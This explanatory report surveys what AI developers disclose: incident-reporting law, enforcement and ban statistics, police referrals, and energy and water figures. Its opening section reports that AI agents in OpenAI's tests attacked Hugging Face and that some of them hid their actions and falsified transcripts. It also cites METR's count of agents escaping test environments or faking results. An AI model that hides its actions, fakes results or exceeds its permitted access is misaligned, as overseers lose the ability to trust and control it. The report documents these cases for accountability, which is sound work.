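| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | None known | Probably | Arguable; the state said no |
| Anthropic's four incidents | None known | Anthropic found none | Probably not |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | None known | None known | Probably not |
| AISI's tests of other companies' models | None known | None known | Probably not |
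| German website | None known | None known | Probably not |
| Meta's internal agent | None known | None known | Probably not |

Only the attack on Hugging Face comes close to fitting the law's wording. In July, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compared the two. Arnold and Llerena thought the models might have used deceptive techniques, but nobody had yet reported whether the agents tried to hide their actions. METR and Redwood's investigation later showed that some agents did try to hide them.

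SB 53's exclusion for tests probably doesn't apply either. It covers only tests designed to elicit the deception itself, and OpenAI was testing hacking skills. KQED, however, reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The hardest question is whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena doubted it, because the attack caused little financial damage and no injuries. The small scale of the faked entries supports their view, but OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control. The state had decided by 10 August that the incident was not reportable, 16 days before the evidence of falsified transcripts came out. The case for reporting is now stronger, though still uncertain.

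The deadline is also weak because it runs from discovery, so it never begins for a company that doesn't search its records. If Anthropic's January incident had been reportable, the 15 days would have begun in August.

No report of a critical safety incident under SB 53 is publicly known. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can submit reports, but the state keeps them confidential. KQED reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about Hugging Face, but that doesn't show that OpenAI filed a report under SB 53.

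### Europe, New York and other triggers

According to Arnold and Llerena, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law define a critical safety incident the same way California does. New York will give developers a shorter deadline of 72 hours to report, but the law still won't require them to report events that the definition leaves out.

The EU's AI Act covers a wider range of incidents. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. These include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for the first report: two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious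 harm.

The five-day category fits the attack on Hugging Face much better than anything in SB 53, because it covers cyberattacks and stolen weights without requiring an injury. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code. However, most of the agents in OpenAI's case ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so it could dispute whether the duty applied to them. That argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that accounted for about 5% of the agents. Meta refused to sign the Code, so only the Act's general wording binds it.

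China has rules aimed more at misuse. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) cites a 2023 measure that requires generative AI providers to promptly inform the authorities when they detect illegal content or misuse.

The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed in the US Congress, would require reports of some events that SB 53 does not cover, including a model hiding its actions from monitoring. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the act applies only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack on Hugging Face and the incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed that summer all began in such tests. Arnold and Llerena would instead base reporting on whether an event reveals something new about a model's capabilities or a failure of safeguards, and would let regulators adjust the list of reportable events over time.

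### What makes companies report in other industries

People in aviation have a reason to report mistakes before anyone is hurt. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines.

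NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names before adding the reports to a public database. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional breach of the rules can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

AI developers have no such protection. OpenAI's disclosure contributed to a subpoena and public criticism, while a company that stays silent about a similar incident may face neither. Arnold and Llerena make the same point about voluntary reporting in general. Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. They say this influenced judgement calls in drafting and redacting their report, but they stand by its conclusions.

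Protection from penalties would suit near misses better than attacks on outsiders, because the outsiders may have a claim for damages. Airlines must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of serious accidents, and the board can demand evidence and decide what to investigate. An investigator with similar powers could have examined OpenAI's handling of the May warnings without the company's consent.

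Cybersecurity law often sets a lower threshold for disclosure than SB 53. Under California's data-breach law, a company must notify residents when an unauthorised person acquires certain unencrypted personal information, even if nobody has yet misused it. Publicly traded companies in the US must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors. The victims of an attack by a model may therefore have to disclose it even if the model's developer does not have to.

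Security researchers also have a shared catalogue, CVE, which gives each publicly known software flaw its own number so that users can check whether they are affected. OpenAI reported the flaws its models had exploited in the internal server to the software's maker, as is normal in the industry. AI has no equally established catalogue of dangerous model behaviour.

Some partial substitutes exist. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, and it wants companies to track such cases systematically, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The OECD runs a public incident monitor. Its entry *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) has an AI-generated summary that links the case to those at OpenAI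 and Anthropic.

Comparing cases can reveal a common cause behind errors that each company might treat as isolated. For example, Irregular built or ran the test environments involved in both Anthropic's and Meta's break-ins. Anthropic alerted Irregular on 27 July, and Meta announced its case nine days later. A good database would also record near misses and the model versions involved, so that researchers could see whether a problem recurs after a company says it has fixed it. The OECD's monitor can list only publicly disclosed incidents, so it cannot show how often models cause harm.

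## What do developers report about use, enforcement and government requests?

Public incident databases miss most of the harm that customers do with a model, because usually only the developer can see the conversations. Developers publish part of what they know in enforcement reports, a format that internet companies created. Google began publishing counts of government requests for user data in 2010 and Twitter followed in 2012, and users could then see how often the companies handed over private data.

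A complete report from an AI developer would include the total numbers of government requests, bans and reports of child sexual abuse. It would also include the number of accounts affected by requests, the share of requests that led the company to disclose data, the reasons for bans, and the number of appeals and how many succeeded.

### The latest counts

The table draws on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* and Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), which cover January to June 2026. It also uses each company's report on government requests from July to December 2025.

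| Measure | Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government requests for data | July–December 2025 | 309 | 22 |
| Requests that led to disclosure | July–December 2025 | 209 (68%) | 9 (41%) |
| Government requests for data | January–June 2026 | 794 | None published by 23 July |
| Banned accounts | January–June 2026 | Not given | 11.4 million |
| Bans by reason | January–June 2026 | Not given | Not given |
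| Appeals | January–June 2026 | Not given | 398,000 |
| Successful appeals | January–June 2026 | Not given | 42,000 |
| Child-safety reports | January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 15,079 |

Google and Meta have published transparency reports for more than a decade, but they have counted government requests across all their products. A reader can't separate requests about Gemini from those about Gmail, or requests about Meta AI from those about Facebook. xAI has the same owner as X, formerly Twitter, whose reports mainly cover posts and accounts. These totals can't usefully be compared with figures from companies that mostly sell AI.

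Governments sent OpenAI 71 requests for data in the second half of 2024 and 794 in the first half of 2026. Most were for account details such as names, email addresses and payment records. Requests for content, meaning what people typed into the service or got back from it, rose from 13 to 146. Police typically need a search warrant for content.

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 83% of content requests and 65% of requests for account details, but only one of ten emergency requests. Its policy allows disclosure without a legal order if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI doesn't explain why the other nine emergency requests failed.

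Anthropic disclosed data in response to a smaller share of government requests than OpenAI did, but 22 requests are too few to conclude that it resists governments more. In its totals, OpenAI counts the accounts whose data it disclosed, whereas Anthropic appears to count every account a government asked about.

OpenAI and Anthropic report US national security requests separately, because the law allows them to publish only broad ranges. OpenAI gives 0–249 for the second half of 2025. Anthropic publishes after a one-year delay and gives 0–99 for 2024. Since both ranges start at zero, readers can't tell whether either company received any requests.

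### Bans and appeals

Anthropic's figures allow two calculations for the first half of 2026:

- Successful appeals per ban: 42,000 ÷ 11,400,000 = 0.37%
- Successful appeals per appeal: 42,000 ÷ 398,000 = 10.6%

Neither figure measures the share of bans that were mistakes. The first is probably too low, because only about 3.5% of bans led to an appeal and some people with a good case will not have appealed. The second is probably too high, because people who did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal. If 10.6% of all bans were mistakes, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts, not 42,000.

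The success rate of appeals has risen. According to Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), about 1,500 of 36,000 appeals, or 4%, succeeded in the second half of 2024. Anthropic may be making more mistakes or reviewing appeals more generously, and the totals are consistent with both.

The number of bans is also hard to interpret. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, 1.45 million in the second half, and nearly eight times as many as that in the first half of 2026. Between the first two periods, it expanded its description of what it counts from violations of its usage policy to include violations of its terms of service and its rules on supported countries. This change might explain some of the first increase but not the second, much larger one.

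Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* confirms that people can lose accounts they created in unsupported locations. The 11.4 million bans could therefore include many people who wanted to use a chatbot that isn't available in their country, as well as criminals and spammers. Allison-Hope and Wallace want companies to use the same methods and categories every year, and a breakdown of bans by reason would be a good first step.

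Anthropic has published one much smaller figure for a single type of misuse. In a study of cyberattack techniques, it analysed 832 accounts it had banned for breaking its rules on hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It doesn't say whether these were all the accounts it banned for that reason, so the figure can't be used to reliably calculate what share of all bans were for hacking.

A fair comparison between companies would need the number of bans per active account. Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans but not how many it has, while OpenAI has published user numbers but no total for bans. Even with both numbers for each company, a higher ban rate could mean more misuse, better detection or stricter rules.

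Child-safety reports are also hard to compare across companies. American companies send them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them to the police. OpenAI sent more than eight times as many as Anthropic, but this doesn't mean its users behave worse. ChatGPT has a very large audience and can generate images. OpenAI also explains that it may send several reports about the same user or file, and that its total includes follow-up reports.

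Anthropic gives more detail on how it finds the material. Software matched 12,614 of its reports to files already known to show abuse, and a classifier found suspected new material in 2,018 more. Another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking or similar dangers. These categories total 14,825, leaving 254 reports unexplained.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish regular reports on how they moderate content, including how they use automated tools and handle complaints. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish these reports. The law covers only some features of Claude.ai, and much of Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) is about blocking web addresses that lead to illegal material.

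### Threat intelligence reports

Threat intelligence reports describe misuse in much more detail. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including hacking, surveillance, fraud and weapons.

In one case, a hacking group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then rewrote the malware until it was no longer detected. The hackers also broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to attack guests' devices. Microsoft had described this hotel method in July, which gives Anthropic's account some independent support.

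Another case concerns suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that programmers had left in the code. They also stole a victim's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack others. A developer that investigated only the account that a stolen key belonged to might therefore blame the victim.

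These cases are good evidence of what attackers can do with current models. The technical traces of the hackers that Anthropic lists can also help defenders recognise an attack. But the cases can't show how common misuse is. Anthropic warns that they "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. It doesn't say how many cases it left out, and it can't count the operations it never detected.

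How Anthropic selected cases also weakens the evidence for the trends it describes. Anthropic says AI carried out or coordinated most of the hacking operations in its report, and concludes that AI's role has become more autonomous. But autonomous operations are more novel, so Anthropic was more likely to include them. The trend may well be real, but a sample chosen for novelty would show a similar one even if ordinary misuse had hardly changed.

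Anthropic also found no hacking cases involving its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and says Mythos's safeguards greatly reduce the model's ability to do harmful hacking tasks. The lack of cases is weak evidence that the safeguards work. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only in June and shut them down for a time because of the export-control directive, so attackers had far less time with them than with its older models.

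OpenAI sometimes publishes cases one at a time. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how the company banned accounts that promoted a supposed think tank based in Israel, whose index of national "sovereignty" favoured Russia. OpenAI added that the campaign seemed to have reached only small audiences, a detail that helps readers avoid assuming that an elaborate operation was effective.

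### Referrals to the police

A company can also contact the police without a request. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, six of them at a school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, DW reported. According to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026), the company had considered telling the Canadian police but decided her activity didn't meet its threshold for a referral.

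The public learned of this decision only after the shooting. About a dozen employees had discussed alerting the police after the user described scenes of gun violence over several days, but management decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI later disclosed that she had evaded the ban with a second account, which it discovered only after the police named her (paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026)). The number of banned accounts can therefore be higher than the number of people a company has stopped.

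Two weeks after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI said that recent changes to its policy would have led it to refer the shooter's messages to the police (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages*, 2026). This claim is hard to check without the messages. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said in September that OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026).

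British Columbia is suing OpenAI in California and argues that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge killings (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). The New York Times (2026) reported that victims' families had filed seven suits in April and that survivors added 30 in early September. These suits may reveal what OpenAI's staff saw, as the copyright suits revealed where Anthropic got its books.

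OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the current procedure. Automated systems flag conversations and trained staff review them in context. The company notifies the police if it sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not named a target, method and time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

On 30 October OpenAI disclosed that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no figure for earlier quarters, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests. Without the earlier figures, readers can't tell whether the new policy increased referrals. They would also need to know how many conversations staff reviewed and how many referrals turned out to be unfounded.

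OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports. One reported that the company had told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his young son and attack police officers. Brazilian authorities held him for 54 days before a court had decided whether the threat was real. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that investigators received only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies.

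OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. It will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but OpenAI has not committed to publishing particular counts. Anthropic's published enforcement figures do not include a count of referrals for violence.

### How people use the models

Companies have disclosed more about ordinary use. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues studied about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Language models sorted the messages by topic and purpose so the researchers did not have to read them. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in a year. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of use, and programming for about 4%.

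The sample covered consumer accounts but not business plans, so it understates how much people use ChatGPT for work. It also excluded people under 18 and users who had opted out of having their conversations used for training. The researchers estimated that ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025.

Anthropic's Economic Index focuses on work. For the September 2025 edition, the company sampled a million conversations from its consumer app and a million records from its API. Claude matched these to a US government catalogue of job tasks. Coding made up 36% of use in the app. Users delegated a task to Claude, instead of working through it together, in 77% of the API records and about half of the app conversations.

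The gap between 4% and 36% for programming probably reflects a real difference between the companies' customers, but OpenAI's figure is a share of messages and Anthropic's is a share of conversations. Neither study can show whether users relied on the answers or whether the answers were any good. Anthropic's index reports shares rather than totals, so it doesn't give the number of users, which is also missing from the company's ban figures.

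Partnership on AI concludes from such work that companies can track how and why people use their models without compromising privacy. The same methods could probably estimate how common some kinds of misuse are. For example, a company could have a model check a random sample of conversations for signs of fraud, then publish the share flagged with a margin of error. The estimate would miss misuse that looks innocent, but it would avoid the selection problem in threat intelligence reports.

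### Use inside the company

Developers also use their own models to build the next ones. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervised this work. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, so Claude was in effect rating its own contribution. Biased ratings could make the estimates too high or too low, but bias is less likely to explain the increase if Anthropic used the same method throughout.

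In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal index of model abilities had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. The company also found that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code.

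The 12% left over from Google DeepMind's 88% is not comparable with Anthropic's 26%, because Google DeepMind counted code changes, while Anthropic rated research and development work, including work that people supervised. The companies' conclusions are compatible, since researchers may still have to wait for experiments to run or for people to make the main decisions.

In an interview reported by The News International in November 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. His remark is hard to reconcile with the company's explanation for Argon's score, unless some of those gains came after the October report. Outsiders can't check that explanation without the index and the computing figures behind it.

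## What is known about the energy, water and carbon costs of models?

AI models run on chips that use a lot of electricity, and many data centres evaporate water to cool the chips. Frontier developers have published only a few figures on either. In the summer of 2025, Google, OpenAI's Sam Altman and the French developer Mistral AI each gave figures for a single exchange with a chatbot. None appears to have published newer figures.

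A model uses energy during training and again each time someone sends it a prompt. Both stages have direct impacts, such as the electricity the chips use and the water that cools them, and embodied impacts, which come from making the chips, servers and buildings. An accurate figure for only one of these impacts can be far below the total.

### How Google measured a prompt

The most detailed account of energy in use comes from a team at Google, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*. They measured the power supplies of the machines behind the Gemini app, including those running the small models that sort and route prompts. They then divided the energy by the number of prompts over the same period. For May 2025, the median text prompt came to 0.24 watt-hours (Wh):

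| Component | Wh per prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips at work | 0.14 |
| Ordinary processors and memory in the same machines | 0.06 |
| Idle machines kept ready for surges and failures | 0.02 |
| Data-centre overhead, such as cooling and power conversion | 0.02 |

Power usage effectiveness, the usual measure of overhead, is a data centre's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computers. Google's average is 1.09, so overhead adds 9% to the energy its computers use. Many earlier studies counted only the chips and ran them under ideal conditions. When Elsworth and colleagues did the same, using only the most efficient data centres, they got 0.10 Wh.

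To convert electricity to carbon, they multiplied it by the emissions per kilowatt-hour (kWh), then added a share of other emissions, chiefly from making the hardware:

0.24 Wh × 94 g per kWh = 0.023 g

0.023 g + 0.010 g = 0.033 g of CO2 equivalent, published as 0.03 g

For water, they left out the overhead energy and multiplied the rest by the 1.15 litres that Google's data centres consume per kWh:

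(0.24 − 0.02) Wh × 1.15 litres per kWh = 0.25 mL

The published figure is 0.26 mL, and rounding probably explains the difference. The study leaves out training, data storage, the user's device and the networks outside the data centre.

### Why the three disclosures can't be ranked

| | Google, Gemini | Altman, ChatGPT | Mistral, Le Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Median text prompt | "Average query" | 400-token reply |
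| Electricity | 0.24 Wh | 0.34 Wh | Not given |
| Carbon | 0.03 g | Not given | 1.14 g |
| Water | 0.26 mL | 0.32 mL | 45 mL |
| Carbon accounting | Credits clean-energy purchases | – | Local grid |
| Water included | Cooling at the data centre | Not stated | Life cycle, including hardware |
| Outside review | None | None | Two consultancies |

Altman, in *The Gentle Singularity*, gave his figures in a parenthesis in June 2025 and didn't explain what they covered or how OpenAI had produced them. The electricity figure is at least plausible. The research group Epoch AI independently estimated about 0.3 Wh for a typical query to GPT-4o, according to Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?*

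Google calculates its median energy per prompt in an unusual way. Elsworth and colleagues worked out each model's average energy per prompt, ranked the models by that average, and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt. If 60% of prompts went to a small model at 0.2 Wh each and 40% to a large one at 2 Wh each, this method would give 0.2 Wh, while the mean would be 0.92 Wh. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few very demanding prompts can distort a mean. The median is a sensible measure of how much energy a typical question uses, but calculating the total requires the mean.

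The method also affects Google's best-known claim of progress, a 33-fold fall in energy per median prompt between May 2024 and May 2025. Elsworth and colleagues credit most of the fall to better models, including smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. If Google moved most simple questions to a small model, the median would fall sharply even if difficult questions used as much energy as before.

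Google's and Mistral's carbon figures use different accounting. Google uses market-based accounting, which credits a company for the clean energy it buys. In 2024, this credit lowered the average emission rate for its data centres from 345 g to 94 g per kWh. At the higher rate, the median prompt comes to about 0.09 g instead of 0.03 g, and Mistral's figure is about 12 times Google's instead of 38 times. The Decoder objects that buying certificates doesn't reduce the emissions of a data centre that runs on fossil fuels. Google's purchases may still add clean power elsewhere, so readers need both numbers. Elsworth and colleagues publish both emission rates but give the per-prompt result only for the lower one.

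Google counts only the water its data centres consume, not the water power stations use to generate their electricity. Mukherjee (2026), in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*, reports that researchers put the real figure far higher when they include this water. Elsworth and colleagues describe their figure of 0.26 mL per query as orders of magnitude below Mistral's 45 mL. But Mistral's figure covers the life cycle, so they ignore the differences in what estimates cover that their own paper warns about.

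Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) is broader than the other two disclosures. Mistral worked with the consultancy Carbone 4 and ADEME, the French agency for ecological transition, and included the manufacture of servers. It also estimated how much its models deplete scarce metals and minerals. Mistral calls the study a "first approximation", partly because nobody has a reliable inventory of what it takes to make the chips.

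Mistral reported a total of 20,400 tonnes of CO2 equivalent and 281,000 cubic metres of water for its model Large 2, but readers can't tell how much of that is from training. Mistral introduces the total as the footprint of training, yet dates it to January 2025, "after 18 months of usage". It released Large 2 only in July 2024, so the 18 months can't all be use of that model.

### What Google added in 2026

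Google still cites the May 2025 measurement, but warns in a footnote to *Innovating across our operations and supply chain* that the result may change as models and users' behaviour change, and that nobody has independently verified it.

Google published new company-wide totals. In 2025 its electricity demand rose 37% and its water consumption rose 34% to 10.9 billion gallons, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). Its greenhouse gas emissions rose 18%, largely because of AI hardware manufacturing. But ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals “Getting Harder”* (2026) reports that emissions from its own operations and purchased electricity fell 2%, which the company attributes to its clean energy purchases.

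These totals also cover Search, YouTube and everything else Google runs, so they don't isolate Gemini's footprint. However, they show that the total footprint can rise even as the footprint of each prompt falls.

### From one prompt to a billion

Suppose a chatbot answers a billion prompts a day at 0.24 Wh each:

0.24 Wh × 1,000,000,000 = 240 MWh a day

That is a constant demand of 10 megawatts, which is small for a service on that scale. But the result depends heavily on what people ask the model to do. None of the three disclosures gives a figure for video or a separate figure for long reasoning, although a model that writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning before a 400-token answer generates 11 times as much text as one that answers directly.

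Agents, which call a model many times to carry out long tasks, can use far more energy. In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He typed 1,138 prompts, which led to more than 14,000 calls to the model and 3.2 billion tokens. He estimates that this used about 170 kWh, or 150 Wh per prompt, roughly 600 times Google's median.

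Hausfather knew his token counts exactly, because Claude Code logs them, but he had to estimate the energy per token. About 96% of the tokens were earlier text that the agent reprocessed at each step. He assumed that reprocessing takes a tenth of the energy of processing new text, because Anthropic charges a tenth of the price. With other assumptions and two other published methods, his estimate ranges from 60 to 290 Wh per prompt. He is also an unusually heavy user. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, similarly estimated about 41 Wh for an entire median session. Even this lower estimate is about 170 times the energy of a median Gemini prompt.

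| One billion prompts a day | Electricity per day |
|---|---|
| All at 0.24 Wh | 240 MWh |
| All with 11 times the energy, for long reasoning | 2,640 MWh |
| 99% at 0.24 Wh and 1% at 150 Wh | 1,738 MWh |
| 90% at 0.24 Wh and 10% at 150 Wh | 15,216 MWh |

In the last two cases the median would still be 0.24 Wh, so a developer could report it truthfully while its electricity use rose more than sixtyfold. A figure for chatbots is therefore now a poor guide to a developer's total electricity use, although Hausfather accepts that Google's and Altman's numbers are "basically right" for short text.

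### Training

Disclosures about training mostly concern older or openly released models. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) collects the available figures. The largest electricity figure is 3,500 MWh, for training Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The imaginary chatbot above would use that much in 15 days, even with only short prompts. A popular model can therefore soon use more electricity answering prompts than it took to train. But this may not hold for the newest frontier models, because their developers haven't published how much energy training used.

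Where a model is trained matters as much for its carbon emissions as how much electricity the training uses. Training BLOOM, an open model developed in France, used 520 MWh and emitted 30 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Training GPT-3 used an estimated 1,287 MWh and emitted an estimated 552 tonnes. BLOOM therefore used 40% as much electricity as GPT-3 but produced only about 5% of the emissions. Training compute alone would not have revealed this difference.

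### How many models come with any figures?

Luccioni and colleagues examined 754 notable models released between 2010 and early 2025. Direct disclosure of energy use or emissions peaked in 2022, when developers published some figures for 10% of that year's models. It then fell as commercial models replaced research ones. By the first quarter of 2025, developers of most new models published neither environmental figures nor enough detail for outsiders to estimate them.

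They then looked at use of each kind of model on OpenRouter, which gives software developers access to many models. In May 2025, 84% of tokens went through models with no disclosure and 2% through models with direct disclosure. OpenRouter's customers aren't typical users, but people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly were no better informed.

In December 2025, Wan and colleagues reported that ten of the 13 companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index disclosed none of the key information on environmental impact. Only IBM and Writer gave the energy and water used in their final training run. The ten include Google and Mistral, although both had published on their models' environmental impact that summer. Those publications probably didn't count because the index covers the building of the specific model it scores. Google had measured only the impact of using its models, and Mistral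 had studied Large 2, while the index scored Mistral Medium 3.

*Hugging Carbon* (2026) found that fewer than 0.2% of the more than two million model repositories on Hugging Face disclose any footprint, and that some of the published values are wrong. Many of those repositories hold small or adapted models, so their missing data matters less for estimating the industry's total footprint than the missing data from a few large developers.

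Outsiders can measure the energy use of open models, but the results also depend on the method. Elsworth and colleagues compared two measurements of Llama 3.1 70B that imply about 0.3 Wh and 1.7 Wh per prompt. One likely cause of the difference is batching, in which a chip processes many users' requests together. Commercial services rely on batching, while one leading benchmark runs a single request at a time.

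For closed models, researchers have to use open ones as stand-ins. Willison notes that reporters turned to Llama models after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google refused to share useful numbers. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* matches closed models to open ones that perform similarly on known hardware. Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reports that, using this method, large models such as Claude Opus and GPT Sol use nearly four times as much energy on average as smaller ones from the same companies. The dashboard's default settings assume gas power at 640 g per kWh and 45% overhead. For the same work on the same computers, these settings give about nine times the electricity emissions that Google's own rates would.

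### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires a general-purpose model's technical documentation to include its known or estimated energy consumption. A provider that doesn't know the figure may base it on the computing resources used. The requirement is listed with details of the model's development, so it seems to apply more to training than to use. It doesn't mention water or carbon. The documentation, including the energy figure, is for regulators, not the public. Providers of open models without systemic risk don't have to prepare it.

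California's SB 253, a climate law unrelated to SB 53, requires American companies to publish their emissions if they do business in the state and have annual revenue above $1 billion. Starting in 2026, they must disclose Scope 1 emissions, from sources they own, and Scope 2 emissions, from the energy they buy. Scope 3, which covers suppliers and other indirect emissions, follows in 2027 (Mayer Brown, 2026). The state moved the first deadline from August to 10 November, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *CARB To Extend Deadline for SB 253 Reporting in 2026* (2026).

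The 2027 reports may be more informative about AI than the 2026 ones. A developer that rents computing from a cloud company usually counts the resulting emissions under Scope 3, so its 2026 report could leave out most of its models' emissions. Even in 2027, SB 253 will require only company totals, which won't separate training from use or one model from another. A recent federal appeals court ruling could also make it harder to track AI's full footprint, according to Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026).

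### Why developers stay silent

OpenAI and Anthropic publish no emissions data or sustainability reports, although both are preparing to sell shares to the public, according to ServerNews' *Конец ESG-эпохи?* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. Until recently, investors would have demanded an explanation. The original report, *AI Giants Are Quiet on Climate in Sign of Post-ESG Wall Street* (Raimonde and Maxwell, 2026), presents the companies' silence as a sign that Wall Street has lost interest in such disclosures.

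Many AI companies guard environmental information "like a trade secret", according to Marketplace's *California tries to track AI's environmental impact* (2026). Luccioni and colleagues reply that food companies also compete but still have to list their ingredients. The analogy is imperfect, because a precise figure for energy per token could help a rival estimate a model's size and running costs. But that is a poor reason to withhold a rounded annual total or the energy used to train an older model.

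Elsworth and colleagues suggest that companies have published little partly because they lack an agreed method of measurement. Without one, a company that counts everything looks worse than a company that counts only its chips. But Google and Mistral published without waiting for a standard. They explained what their figures included, so readers can adjust them to some extent. Altman's number is much less useful because he didn't explain what it included.

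Companies may also fear that the public will misuse their figures, but Luccioni and colleagues show that misleading figures spread without company disclosure too. They traced the popular claim that a ChatGPT query uses 3 Wh to a remark by the chairman of Google's parent company, who said an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a search. Someone then multiplied Google's 2009 figure for the energy of a search by ten. Of 100 news articles they checked in April 2025, 53 repeated the 3 Wh figure or the comparison with a search. The 3 Wh figure was probably about ten times too high for short queries, and OpenAI could have corrected it at any time by publishing a measurement and its method.

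## What do developers tell governments but not the public?

European regulators can ask a developer for a model's energy figures, which the developer does not have to share with anyone else. Developers also privately give governments unreleased models, risk assessments and incident reports. The White House has refused to publish the framework under which it reviews powerful models before release.

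### The confidential channels

| Recipient | What developers send | Who can read it | Does freedom-of-information law apply? | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Models to test, before or after release | Federal testers | Yes, with exemptions | Some test reports |
| White House and security agencies, under the 2026 framework | Powerful closed models, for up to 30 days; customer lists | Officials in several agencies | Yes, but the government has claimed exemptions for every record it found | Nothing official about the rules |
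| UK AI Security Institute | Models to test, typically before release | The institute's staff | Yes, with exemptions | Some test reports |
| EU AI Office | Safety frameworks, risk reports, serious incidents; technical documentation on request | EU officials bound by confidentiality | Yes, with exceptions | Summaries by the developer, where necessary |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of risks from internal use; critical safety incidents | Staff who need to know | No, SB 53 exempts both | Yearly anonymised information on incidents, from 2027 |

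CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and began as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, though no law required them to, the agency and its British counterpart published joint reports on an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, each within a month of the model's release.

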